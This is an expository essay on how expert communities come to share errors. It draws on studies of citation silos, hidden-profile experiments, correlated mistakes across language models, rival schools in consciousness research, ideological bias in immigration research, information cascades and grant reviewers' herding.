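Both views have survived in the dispute over dietary salt, unlike in the myositis literature, where one crowded out the other. The World Health Organization recommends that adults eat less salt, because high intakes raise blood pressure. Critics argue that very low intakes carry risks of their own, which may cancel the benefit. In *Why do we think we know what we know?*, Trinquart, Johns and Galea (2016) examined 269 reports from 1978 to 2014, ranging from clinical trials to letters, on the claim that cutting a population's salt intake prevents heart disease, strokes or deaths. They classed 54 per cent as supporting the claim, 33 per cent as contradicting it and 13 per cent as inconclusive.

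The odds of one report citing another were 1.51 times as high when both had reached the same conclusion, after allowing for publication date, type of report and the journal's standing. If authors had a 15 per cent chance of citing a given paper from the other camp, they would have about a 21 per cent chance of citing a comparable paper from their own. This preference is too modest to support Trinquart and colleagues' description of the community as "divided into two silos", meaning subgroups that exchange little information. However, they did not record whether authors cited a paper to endorse it or to attack it, so approving citations between the camps may have been rarer than the figures imply.

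The collaboration data look more siloed, with about five in six co-authorships between people on the same side. Part of this is automatic, however, because Trinquart and colleagues inferred each author's position from the reports they had signed, and any two co-authors have signed at least one report together.

Systematic reviews are meant to gather all the relevant studies on a question, but ten reviews of salt and health differed widely in which studies they included. They drew on 48 studies between them. If one review included a study, the chance that another also did was only 27 per cent, and for randomised trials it was 15 per cent. Reviews were also more likely to include studies that agreed with their conclusions. Those that favoured salt reduction had a 44 per cent chance of including any given supportive study, compared with 23 per cent for the other reviews. Those that came out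 against it had a 42 per cent chance of including any given contradictory study, compared with 14 per cent for the others.

Reviewers may have picked the studies that suited them, or they may have set different rules about which patients and outcomes to count, and the studies that met those rules then determined the conclusion. Trinquart and colleagues think the disagreement is too large for different rules to explain, but with only ten reviews it is hard to be sure. Either way, a doctor who read just one review would have seen only part of the evidence without knowing it.

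Unequal citation is sometimes justified. Supporters of salt reduction maintain that the evidence as a whole clearly favours them, and if it does, they have good reason to cite supportive work more often. Trinquart and colleagues took no position on whether it does. An outsider is still better placed with the salt literature than with the myositis papers, because anyone who looks it up will soon find that experts disagree.

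### What groups leave undiscussed

Evidence that reaches some members of a community may never reach the rest. Psychologists study this with hidden profiles, problems in which the group's combined facts show which option is best, but each member's own facts favour a worse one. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) illustrated the idea with seven facts for one option and four for another, split among three people.

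Suppose the three people are doctors choosing between treatments A and B, and all the facts are equally convincing. All three know the same four facts for B and the same single fact for A. Each also knows two facts for A that the others do not. Each doctor therefore knows three facts for A and four for B, and prefers B. Together, however, they know seven facts for A and four for B.

If each doctor has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact she knows, a fact known to all three comes up with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66, and a fact known to only one comes up with probability 0.3. On average, the doctors mention 2.6 facts for B (4 × 0.66) and 2.5 for A (0.66 + 6 × 0.3). Each doctor learns an average of 1.2 new facts for A, so she ends up with 4.2 for A, barely more than the 4 she has for B. If the doctors also argue for the treatment they already prefer, as Stasser and Titus expected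 people to do, even fewer of the facts for A will come up.

To test this, Stasser and Titus had groups of four students choose among three invented candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good and four bad. In some groups, everyone read the full profiles. In others, each student saw only two of A's good points but all four bad ones, and the experimenters split up the rest of the information so that the group together still had everything. They warned all the students that other members might have information they lacked.

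When every member had read all the information, 15 of 18 groups chose A, compared with only 7 of 38 when the good points were divided among members. Discussion made matters worse in the groups whose information favoured B, raising support for B from 61 per cent of members to 75 per cent. Afterwards, members also remembered more of the chosen option's good points, most of which they had known from the start.

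Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to help, so in about half of the groups with scattered information they gave two members facts favouring B and two others facts favouring C. These groups did no better. All seven groups that chose A happened to include at least two people who preferred A beforehand. Arguments between supporters of the two inferior options were apparently not enough to bring out the case for the best one.

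Discussing facts that everyone already knows seems to add little. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about the facts they had in common, but only how much they discussed the facts they did not all have affected how well they decided. Making a group bigger doesn't necessarily help. Tausczik and Huang, in *The Impact of Group Size on the Discovery of Hidden Profiles*, ran online discussions with up to 32 people and found that medium-sized groups worked best. Larger groups brought out more facts but had more trouble clearing up misunderstandings.

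The problem is probably smaller in a research field than in these experiments. The students had no reason to value their private facts, whereas scientists build careers on reporting what nobody else knows and have years to do it. Stasser and Titus also limited their argument to matters of judgement, where no accepted method can prove one answer correct. In a field that can settle a question by experiment, one person with the right result should have a better chance of persuading the rest.

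Shared reading harms experts' judgement when what they have all read is unrepresentative of what the community knows. For example, some specialists had read the reviews of β-amyloid but not the six critical papers. Shared reading is not harmful in itself, since the groups that read everything did far better than the others.

### AI tools and the choice of topics

Researchers can also narrow a field through the topics they choose and the papers they build on. Attention in science is usually very uneven. Half of the salt reports received two citations or fewer from the others, while a tenth received 25 or more. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, asked whether attention is more concentrated in research that uses AI. They analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025 and used a language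 model to identify about 311,000 that had applied AI methods. The most common methods included support vector machines, which sort data into classes, and neural networks for analysing images, and most of the methods were not chatbots.

Individual scientists who used AI published three times as many papers a year as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.4 years sooner. But the AI-assisted papers covered a narrower range of subjects. Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, then measured how widely batches of papers spread. Batches of AI-assisted papers spread 4.63 per cent less than batches of other papers. They found the difference in all six sciences and in more than 70 per cent of about 200 subfields.

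Citations were also spread less evenly among AI papers, with a Gini coefficient of 0.754, compared with 0.690 for other papers. The coefficient is 0 when every paper gets the same number of citations and approaches 1 when one paper gets them all. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22 per cent less likely to cite one another. Hao and colleagues infer that researchers gather around a few popular results without building on each other's work, and so duplicate more of it. They found that AI use is concentrated in areas with plentiful data, which would explain the narrower range of topics. Funding priorities and a topic's earlier impact made almost no difference.

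The paper's title overstates what this comparison shows. AI papers made up only 0.75 per cent of the total, so a narrow spread among them would narrow science as a whole only if they replaced work on other subjects. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect, and ambitious scientists may simply be quicker to adopt new tools. The contraction is also small, and papers citing a given AI paper ranged slightly more widely than those citing a non-AI paper. Some concentration may be useful, since several teams working on one problem can check each other's results. But AI's share of papers has grown at least tenfold in each of the six sciences since 1980, so a small effect could come to matter more.

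### The same mistakes from different models

Scientists who ask language models about their subject share a source more directly than those who read the same literature. Consulting several models protects them from one model's mistakes only if the others make different ones, and so far models often make the same mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Some agreement above chance is expected even among people who have never met, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But that cannot explain why models from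 the same company agreed more than models from different companies. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even across companies, so although they make fewer mistakes, a second model is less likely to catch those that remain.

Voting among models has had disappointing results for this reason. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among fifteen models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the vote could not show which one. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* studied a panel of nine AI judges whose votes were worth about two independent ones, and found that their unanimous answers were right 91 per cent of the time. A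 right answer there meant the majority view of 100 people, so when the judges were unanimously wrong, they had all disagreed with that majority, which is not always an error of fact.

Whether language models all fail on the same question also depends on the form of the question. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) covers 67 models and finds that almost every multiple-choice question was answered correctly by at least one model, while some open-ended questions in mathematics and programming were answered correctly by none. A set of difficult science questions showed either pattern, depending on whether the models were given a list of answers. Researchers mostly ask questions without answer options, so multiple-choice tests may understate how often every model they consult will fail.

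Shared errors also appear in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and reports an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, which would make the three equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. It gives the usual correlation for human forecasters as 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research, and the comparison is fair only if the questions were equally hard to predict. When an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, so their errors correlate even if they share no sources.

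## How shared methods and values shape findings

Experts who have never met or read the same papers can still make the same mistakes if they learned the same methods or entered the field with the same values.

Selection can make the members of a field think alike even if they don't influence one another. Suppose students are evenly split over a disputed theory, and a career in the field has three stages: applying for a doctorate, getting a job and staying in it. If 80 per cent of those who accept the theory pass each stage but only half of the doubters do, believers will outnumber doubters by about four to one, although nobody has changed their mind. The ratio would be the same whether doubters left because the work bored them or because hiring committees thought less of them.

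Training further narrows the range of methods a field uses. Doctoral students usually learn whatever techniques their supervisor's laboratory is equipped for, and after five years of practice they have good reason to keep using them. If those techniques are better at detecting the evidence that one theory predicts, a school of researchers can do honest work that supports that theory for decades. This may have happened in research on consciousness.

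### How each school studies consciousness

Neuroscientists have several rival theories of how brain activity gives rise to experience. According to global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), people become conscious of something when a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, broadcasts information about it widely. Integrated information theory (IIT) equates consciousness with a network's power to influence itself, and its supporters expect to find consciousness mainly towards the back of the brain. Recurrent processing theory attributes experience to loops of activity between lower and higher brain areas.

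In 2022, Yaron and colleagues published ConTraSt, a database of 412 experiments whose authors had interpreted their results in light of these theories or a fourth, higher-order thought theory. They recorded each experiment's methods and findings, and took the authors' interpretations at face value. They then trained a computer program to predict from the methods alone which theory an experiment would support. The program was right for 80 per cent of the experiments left out of its training. Predictions based only on how often experiments supported each theory would have been right 68 per cent of the time.

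The most useful clue to which theory of consciousness an experiment supported was whether it studied states or contents. A study of states might compare people who are awake with people who are asleep or under anaesthetic. In a study of contents, everyone is awake, and researchers look at what changes in the brain when someone sees a particular image. Of the experiments that supported integrated information theory (IIT), 79 per cent studied states. Of those that supported global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), 73 per cent studied contents, as did 97 per cent of those that supported recurrent processing theory.

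Another clue was whether participants had to report what they experienced. Of the experiments supporting IIT, 85 per cent did not require reports, while 58 per cent of those supporting GNWT did. This could affect the results, because someone who must press a button on seeing a face also has to decide and prepare to respond. Deciding and preparing may involve the prefrontal cortex, where GNWT predicts activity linked to consciousness.

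Only 15 per cent of the experiments challenged any theory, and 7 per cent tested the predictions of more than one. Researchers who set out to test a prediction challenged a theory more often than those who brought in a theory afterwards to explain their results, so some of the one-sidedness probably comes from interpretation after the fact. But the timings found in explicit tests also fit the theories they supported suspiciously well. GNWT predicts that the brain activity linked to consciousness comes late, and recurrent processing theory predicts that it comes early. In explicit tests, the activity appeared after 340 milliseconds on average in experiments supporting GNWT and after 228 in those supporting recurrent processing. Across all the experiments, the averages were much closer, at 290 and 246.

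Part of this pattern may have a more innocent explanation. Mudrik and colleagues (2025) suggest that the theories may be about different things, in which case each school would naturally choose different experiments. The database offers some support for this. When Yaron and colleagues analysed studies of states and studies of contents separately, the experimental technique or procedure predicted the supported theory only slightly better than chance, or no better at all. Much of the original program's success therefore came from differences in which of the two subjects the schools preferred. Even so, a long list of supporting experiments is weak evidence for a theory if its school rarely runs experiments that could count against it.

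ConTraSt cannot separate selection from influence because it describes papers, not careers. A neuroscientist may study sleep because she trained in a sleep laboratory, because colleagues recommended it, or because she already believed IIT and expected sleep studies to support it.

### Rival camps agree on a test

One way round this problem is an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design a study together and settle in advance what each result would mean. The Cogitate Consortium organised one for IIT and GNWT. Leaders of both camps, including Stanislas Dehaene for GNWT and Giulio Tononi for IIT, were among the co-authors of its published plan, *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023). Forecasters who disagree about AI risk have also tried adversarial collaboration.

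*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols, each clearly visible for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Participants had to respond only to a few target images, so the researchers could study brain activity on trials that required no response. They used brain scanners for 120 people, magnetic sensors for 102 and implanted electrodes for 34 patients. Researchers who favoured neither theory collected and analysed the data. They refined the analysis on a third of the sample before testing the theories' predictions on the rest.

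| Disputed question | IIT | GNWT |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold information about what someone sees? | Predicted the back of the brain. Activity there revealed both what kind of image people saw and which way a face was turned. | Predicted the prefrontal cortex as well. Activity there revealed the kind of image but, for the most part, not which way a face was turned. |
| How does activity change while the image stays visible? | Predicted activity at the back for as long as the image lasts. Some electrodes showed this, but information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second. | Predicted a burst in the prefrontal cortex when the image appears and another when it vanishes. The first burst occurred, but the second was almost entirely absent. |
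| Which areas work in step? | Predicted lasting synchrony among areas at the back. The synchrony was brief. | Predicted brief synchrony between the prefrontal cortex and areas that respond to the image. The planned measure did not show it, but a second measure did. |

Neither theory passed, but GNWT's failure is more damaging. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the double burst that GNWT predicted, and a later search with looser criteria found only one that did. The method could detect the pattern, because it did so in ten electrodes elsewhere in the brain. The evidence against IIT's prediction of lasting synchrony is weaker. Few patients had electrodes in the right places, and one of the main comparisons used data from only four patients.

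Both camps could also keep their theories if their predictions failed. Ferrante and colleagues tested claims about where and when consciousness appears in the brain, because the mathematical core of each theory is hard to test directly. They pointed out that theorists could therefore revise those claims without changing the core. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a 2026 article on how researchers test these theories, the consortium declined to name a winner and supporters of GNWT published their own reading of the data.

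Relations between the schools were also poor. In 2023, after the consortium presented its first results, more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. But collaboration has continued. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out a new test in monkeys and mice, and its authors include Tononi and the GNWT researcher Lionel Naccache.

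Both schools had to accept the same data from the collaboration, so it mattered less whether selection or influence had divided them. The collaboration was not designed to answer that question. The agreed design could still have favoured assumptions that both schools shared. All the participants were awake and looking at clearly visible images, so the study provides little evidence about states such as sleep, which are the source of most of the support for IIT.

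### Why economists cite economists

Economics, unlike consciousness research, is known for a single set of methods that nearly everyone in the field accepts. In *The Superiority of Economists*, Fourcade, Ollion and Algan (2015) used citation data to measure how much American economists rely on their own field. In 1997, 81 per cent of citations in economics were to other work in economics, compared with 59 per cent in political science, 53 per cent in anthropology and 52 per cent in sociology for work in their own fields. Articles in the leading American political science journal cited the top 25 economics journals more than five times as often as articles in the leading economics journal cited the top 25 political science journals.

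Fourcade and colleagues also say that the most senior economists tightly manage their profession. The economist Paul Krugman, whose reaction appears in Bruegel's *The superiority of economists*, understood them to mean that steep differences in prestige and wide agreement about what counts as good work make successful economists arrogant.

Economists can argue that their low rate of citing other fields is a sign of maturity. A discipline with strong shared methods can build on its own results, and its members don't need to keep turning to other fields to argue about basics. Outsiders may cite economists so often because they find economists' statistical tools useful, while sociologists' theories may be harder to use in an economic model.

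This is a fair reply to anyone who treats the 81 per cent as proof of groupthink, because a count of citations cannot show whether the uncited work would have changed anybody's conclusions. But the defence is weaker when economists study something their usual methods handle badly. Agreement on methods makes it easier to catch mistakes in applying them, but harder to notice that they don't suit the question. If bankers take risks because their colleagues do, for instance, a model in which each banker calculates alone will leave out that influence, and a referee trained on the same model may not notice.

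The citation figures would look much the same whether economists' reading habits came from influence or selection. Senior economists may discourage outside reading through their control of jobs and journals, or economics may attract people who already like formal models and have little interest in sociology.

### Political uniformity in social psychology

Shared values can affect research in a similar way. In *Political diversity will improve social psychological science*, Duarte, Crawford and colleagues (2015) argue that academic psychology once had considerable political diversity but lost nearly all of it over fifty years, leaving a field of liberals in the American sense. They worry about which questions psychologists ask, how they word them and which results they examine most closely, but they do not accuse their colleagues of dishonesty.

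Suppose a team measures "denial of environmental problems" partly by asking whether the earth has plenty of resources if people learn how to develop them. Someone who says yes may be denying a problem or may just be optimistic about technology. If nobody on the team or among its reviewers shares that optimism, the question will probably stay in, and the team will report that optimists are in denial. A few conservatives in the group might have objected early. Duarte and colleagues expect such dissenters to reduce confirmation bias and improve the majority's thinking.

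No one knows how many dissenters a field needs to sustain organised scepticism. In a chapter on political bias in the social sciences, Jussim and colleagues (2023) speculate that scepticism about politically charged topics starts to fail when one side outnumbers the other by about three to one. They say the threshold may vary between fields.

The most direct test so far is *Is the Political Slant of Psychology Research Related to Scientific Replicability?* (Reinero, Wills and colleagues, 2020), which used 194 psychology articles that other researchers had tried to replicate. A group of psychology doctoral students and a group of liberal, moderate and conservative US residents recruited online rated how liberal or conservative the original findings were. The team chose its analysis before seeing the data and included members who expected different results, among them Jarret Crawford, a co-author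 of the 2015 argument.

In psychology, liberal findings replicated about as well as conservative ones, whatever the politics of the people rating their slant. There was modest evidence that findings with a strong slant in either direction replicated less well. The similar replication rates for liberal and conservative findings count against the idea that psychologists accept weak results when they like the conclusion, because liberal findings should then have failed more often.

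The replication evidence does little to rebut the example of the environmental questionnaire. A second team using the same loaded question would probably get the same answer, so the study would replicate and still be misleading. A test of published findings also cannot detect studies that nobody ran, and the sample included only articles that someone had thought worth replicating. The critics' claim about careless acceptance of liberal results therefore looks weaker than it did in 2015, but their claim about the framing of questions remains largely untested.

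Duarte and colleagues think the field probably became uniform through self-selection, a hostile climate and discrimination, but their evidence does not show how much each contributes. Reinero and colleagues did not study the question, since they rated findings rather than the people who produced them.

Somewhat better evidence exists on whether teachers pass on their politics, though it concerns undergraduates. Baum, Endara and Paulson (2026) compared students who took the same course with different instructors, reasoning that students rarely time a required course to suit a professor's politics. Taking about three more courses with Democratic instructors did not detectably change which party students belonged to at the end of college. This design separates influence from selection, and the result suggests that instructors convert few undergraduates. Doctoral supervisors could still strongly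 influence which questions their students think worth asking.

### Seventy-one teams, one dataset

Researchers who study immigration often have strong views about it. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) examined whether those views affect results, using an earlier experiment in which 158 researchers formed 71 teams. All the teams used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Before they began, each researcher said whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed.

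The 71 teams first reproduced a published study that had found no effect, then extended it as they saw fit. They produced 1,253 estimates, and no two teams reached the same set of numbers. The estimate at the 10th percentile was that a one-point rise in immigrants' share of the population cut support for social programmes by 7 percentage points, while the estimate at the 90th was that it raised support by 5. Experts with the same evidence can therefore disagree a great deal when they choose their own methods. If all the teams had learned the same conventions, their estimates would probably have been much closer together, and an outsider might have taken the agreement for certainty.

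Borjas and Breznau classed 31 teams as pro-immigration, 31 as moderate and 9 as anti-immigration. On average, the pro-immigration teams' estimates were 3.3 percentage points higher than those of the anti-immigration teams. The gap grew to 8.5 points when Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the teams' size, skills, experience and academic disciplines.

About two-thirds of that adjusted gap came from combinations of five decisions, such as which countries to include and whether to measure immigration by the number of immigrants living in a country or the number arriving each year. No single decision mattered much. Other participants, who rated each team's research design without seeing its results, gave the moderate teams the highest marks. This doesn't prove that the moderates were right, because reviewers may prefer conventional designs.

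The organisers of the original experiment concluded that researchers' characteristics did not explain the differences in the teams' results. Borjas and Breznau reply that this analysis held the teams' design decisions constant. If ideology affects results through those decisions, holding them constant hides the effect. This methodological objection is sound, but it doesn't show that the effect exists.

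Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, dispute Borjas and Breznau's finding that researchers' ideology shapes their results. Borjas and Breznau had given each category of disciplinary background its own baseline. Four teams were each the only team in their category, so their baselines fitted them exactly and they had no effect on the estimated role of ideology. Together they had supplied 80 estimates that went against the hypothesis. When Auspurg and Brüderl changed the coding so that these teams affected the estimate, the link between ideology and results was no longer statistically significant. According to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, the critics found no significant link in 81 of the 84 versions of the analysis they ran.

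Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, deny that there was any coding error and see no reason to correct their conclusions. In a June 2026 version of the reply, they also noted that their critics had re-examined more than ten studies and found fault with every one, which they took as a sign of possible bias. The critics may be biased, but that doesn't answer the point about the four teams. In their original paper, Borjas and Breznau had run 883 versions of the analysis themselves and found a link in 88 per cent of them, using a looser standard of significance. Each side's count depends on which versions it thought reasonable to include.

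The result is weak evidence whether or not the coding was an error, because it depends on how four of 71 teams are classified. The experiment had only nine anti-immigration teams, too few to measure a modest effect of ideology or to rule one out.

Every team in Borjas and Breznau's study had the same data and worked separately, which removes two of the usual explanations for researchers' findings. But nobody can assign political views at random. A researcher's training may have shaped both her opinion of immigration and her choice of statistical model, and the two would then be correlated even if her politics had no effect on her work. Borjas and Breznau adjusted for academic discipline to address this, which is the adjustment their critics dispute.

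## How colleagues' opinions and careers shift judgement

The 71 immigration teams worked separately, but most experts know some of their colleagues' opinions before giving their own. An economist reads other people's forecasts before publishing hers, and a member of a grant panel hears the first speaker's verdict before giving a score. Experts herd when they move towards their colleagues' opinions, either because they learn from them or because they want to protect their own reputations. Learning from colleagues is usually sensible, but it can lead a whole community to the wrong conclusion even if nobody in it is lazy or afraid.

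### How a cascade starts

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that rational people can fall into an information cascade after only two choices.

Suppose doctors decide one after another whether to adopt a new treatment, which is equally likely to be better or worse than the old one. Each doctor has private evidence, perhaps from a few patients, that correctly indicates which treatment is better 70 per cent of the time. Doctors can see what earlier doctors chose but not their evidence.

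The first doctor follows her own evidence. The second can infer her evidence from her choice. If his own evidence agrees with hers, he makes the same choice. If it conflicts, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin. When the first two doctors choose differently, the third learns nothing from them on balance and is in the same position as the first.

If the first two both adopt the treatment, however, the third should adopt it too, even if her own evidence is unfavourable. The probability of two adoptions in a row is 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3/2), or 0.595, if the treatment is better, and 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7/2), or 0.195, if it is worse. Seeing both adoptions moves the odds to about 3 to 1 in the treatment's favour. The third doctor's unfavourable evidence lowers the odds to about 1.3 to 1, so adopting is still the better bet. Since she would have adopted the treatment whatever her evidence, the fourth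 doctor learns nothing from her choice. He faces the same odds as she did, and so does every later doctor.

The same thing happens in reverse if the first two doctors reject the treatment. If the treatment really is better, the chance of a correct cascade after two doctors is 59.5 per cent, and of a wrong one 19.5 per cent. In the remaining 21 per cent of cases, the two doctors have made different choices from each other and the process starts again. The chance of ending in a wrong cascade is therefore 0.195/(0.595 + 0.195), or about 25 per cent.

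A doctor who ignored everyone else would be wrong 30 per cent of the time, and a thousand doctors who watch one another do only slightly better. A majority vote among three doctors who had decided separately would be wrong about 22 per cent of the time. If 101 doctors pooled their evidence, they would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times.

Bikhchandani and colleagues apply the argument to journal referees. A referee who learns that another journal has rejected a paper should lean towards rejecting it, so unlucky early rejections can make a good paper unpublishable. But a cascade needs choices that reveal little of the evidence behind them, and a numerical estimate reveals more than a yes or no. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a 1991 proof by Lee that people who can choose from a continuous range generally converge on the right answer. Researchers also publish their data and reasons, which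 should protect a field from cascades as long as other people read them.

### What breaks a cascade

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the theory with two urns. Each subject privately saw a draw from one of the urns, without being told which, and then publicly guessed the urn. Correct guesses earned money. When the early guesses matched, later subjects had good reason to follow them regardless of their own draws, and cascades formed in most of the rounds where this happened. The sequences were short, so the experiment is better evidence about how cascades start than about how long they last.

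Cascades should in theory be fragile, because each depends on one or two people's evidence, however many others have followed. A public announcement slightly weaker than one person's private evidence can therefore make people consult their own evidence again. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect for a sequence of 1,000 people whose private evidence is right 75 per cent of the time. Without public announcements, they reach the correct cascade 81 per cent of the time. An average of one announcement per sequence raises this to 86 per cent, and an average of ten raises it to 98 per cent. Early announcements are riskier. If a vague report comes out before anyone has chosen, the first few choices may reveal less about people's own evidence, and some of those who choose later can be worse off.

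A well-informed person late in the sequence can also break a cascade, because she has reason to trust her own evidence over the crowd's. If she goes first, everyone else copies her and the group never learns what the others knew. Bikhchandani and colleagues therefore suggest that the least accurate people should ideally decide first, though they doubt this would happen spontaneously. A committee chair could approximate this order by asking junior members to speak before senior members.

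Cascades may be harder to break among real experts than in the model, where everybody knows that the later followers added no new information. A doctor who sees a thousand colleagues using a treatment usually cannot tell how many of them checked whether it works, and she may take their number as strong evidence that it does.

### Being wrong alone

People in a cascade give their honest best guess. In Scharfstein and Stein's (1990) model, from *Herd Behavior and Investment*, managers instead copy one another's investments and ignore substantial private information to protect their reputations in the labour market. This is inefficient for society but can be rational for the manager. A manager who loses money alone looks incompetent, so it is safer to invest as others do and be able to blame the market if everyone loses.

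Suppose an economist thinks a recession is 60 per cent likely, but all her colleagues forecast growth. If she predicts a recession, she gains one unit of reputation if she is right and loses three if she is wrong. If she forecasts growth, her reputation stays the same either way. Her expected change in reputation from predicting a recession is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6, so she forecasts growth even though she thinks a recession is more likely. She would predict a recession only if she were more than 75 per cent sure of it. If she instead gained three units for being right and lost one for being wrong, she would predict a recession even if she thought it only 30 per cent likely. Only data can therefore show whether career concerns push professional forecasters together or apart.

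She could also leave the recession out of her report. Some International Monetary Fund staff later said that fear for their careers had discouraged them from speaking up before 2008. Other people go further and endorse a view they reject. In *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues recall that some subjects in Asch's conformity experiments gave wrong answers because they did not want to spoil the experimenter's results or anger the others.

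An outsider may be unable to tell these cases apart, because the economist does not predict a recession in any of them. An anonymous survey would reveal her doubts only if she still has them. If she is in a cascade, her colleagues would learn something only if she published the evidence that first made her expect a recession.

### What grant reviewers do when they see other scores

Teplitskiy and his team ran an experiment on expert reviewers in a competition for medical research proposals. They recruited 277 faculty members at seven American medical schools to review 47 short proposals for tackling health problems with computation. Each reviewer gave a proposal an overall score from 1 to 8. Most then saw a range of scores, such as 2 to 5, which the team had made up but attributed to other reviewers. The range was always entirely above or entirely below the reviewer's own score. A control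 group saw only their own scores again. The organisers based the awards on the original scores, so the experiment did not affect anyone's funding.

Reviewers changed their scores in 47 per cent of the 393 reviews in which they saw invented scores attributed to other reviewers, and in none of the 30 control reviews. All but one of the changes went towards the invented scores, and most were by a single point. Small changes can still matter when few proposals win. Teplitskiy and colleagues calculated that only two of six winners would have kept their place if the revised scores had decided the awards. It made no difference whether the invented scores were attributed to the reviewer's own discipline or a different one.

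The reviewers who changed their scores need not have given in to social pressure, since they were anonymous to one another and had little to gain by conforming. They believed that several colleagues all disagreed with them in the same direction, which is a good reason to think again. A standard statistical model implies that they should nearly always have changed their scores at least a little. By that standard, the reviewers who kept their scores were too attached to their own opinions. The changes could only add noise because the colleagues' scores were fictitious, but the reviewers had no way of knowing that.

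Women reviewers changed their scores about 13 percentage points more often than men, after allowing for rank, citations, confidence and other differences. The gap was widest in subfields with few women and disappeared in those where about 60 per cent of the reviewers were women. The most highly cited tenth of reviewers changed their scores about 25 percentage points less often than the less cited half.

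The people who held firm do not seem to have been better judges. Men's original scores were no closer than women's to the average of the other reviewers, and highly cited reviewers' scores were no closer than anyone else's. This test is imperfect because it treats the average as correct, so it misses any error the reviewers shared. Still, a committee whose members revise their scores will give extra weight to whoever changes theirs least. Adding people with a different perspective may achieve little if they are the first to give way.

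Teplitskiy and colleagues also think that sharing scores makes committees more cautious. Reviewers lowered very high scores 64 per cent of the time but raised very low ones only 24 per cent of the time, so a risky proposal that attracts both would tend to end up with a lower overall score. However, reviewers who gave the top scores could see only lower ones, and those who gave the bottom scores could see only higher ones, so the gap may reflect differences between the two groups of people. In the middle of the scale, where chance decided whether reviewers saw higher or lower scores, they changed their own about half the time in either case.

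In *Conservatism Gets Funded*, Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021) added a second experiment with 92 reviewers, 50 proposals and $250,000 in awards. This time they randomly assigned reviewers to see low, moderate or high scores. Across both experiments, reviewers who saw scores lower than their own reduced theirs by an average of 0.76 points, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.45. Among reviewers who had started in the middle of the scale, the figures were 0.63 and 0.56, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The gap widened to 0.91 against 0.51 when Lane and colleagues compared each reviewer's responses to several proposals. Lower scores probably do influence reviewers more than higher ones, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

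Reviewers in the second experiment also explained their decisions. One cut a proposal's score from 5 to 3 after seeing fake scores of 1 to 3, saying that the applicants had not described how they would allow for an outside factor that alters gut bacteria. That flaw may well have been real. But reviewers who saw low scores seem to have gone looking for faults and found some, and they might have found just as many in proposals they did not re-examine.

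The strength of influence varies by setting. A randomised trial at a large machine-learning conference, covering 1,544 papers, found no sign that the reviewer who opened the discussion of a paper swayed the decision. Unlike the medical reviewers, who saw only numbers, these reviewers exchanged arguments. Boudreau notes that research on cause and effect in this area has been limited, in a chapter revised in January 2026 that reviews the randomised experiments on working peer-review systems.

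### Reviewers and their co-authors

A reviewer's judgement may also depend on her ties to the people she is judging. *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues, 2018) examined the reviews of 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted to the journal *PLOS ONE* in 2011 and 2012. Reviewers could see who the authors were. The researchers counted the co-authorship links between each reviewer and the manuscript's nearest author. A past co-author was one step away, a co-author's co-author two, and everyone else three or more.

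Reviewers scored papers from 1 (reject) to 4 (accept), and scores were about 0.11 points higher for each step closer the reviewer was to the author through co-authorship. A past co-author therefore gave about 0.22 points more than a reviewer at least three steps away. This is roughly a fifth of the difference between "minor revisions" and "accept".

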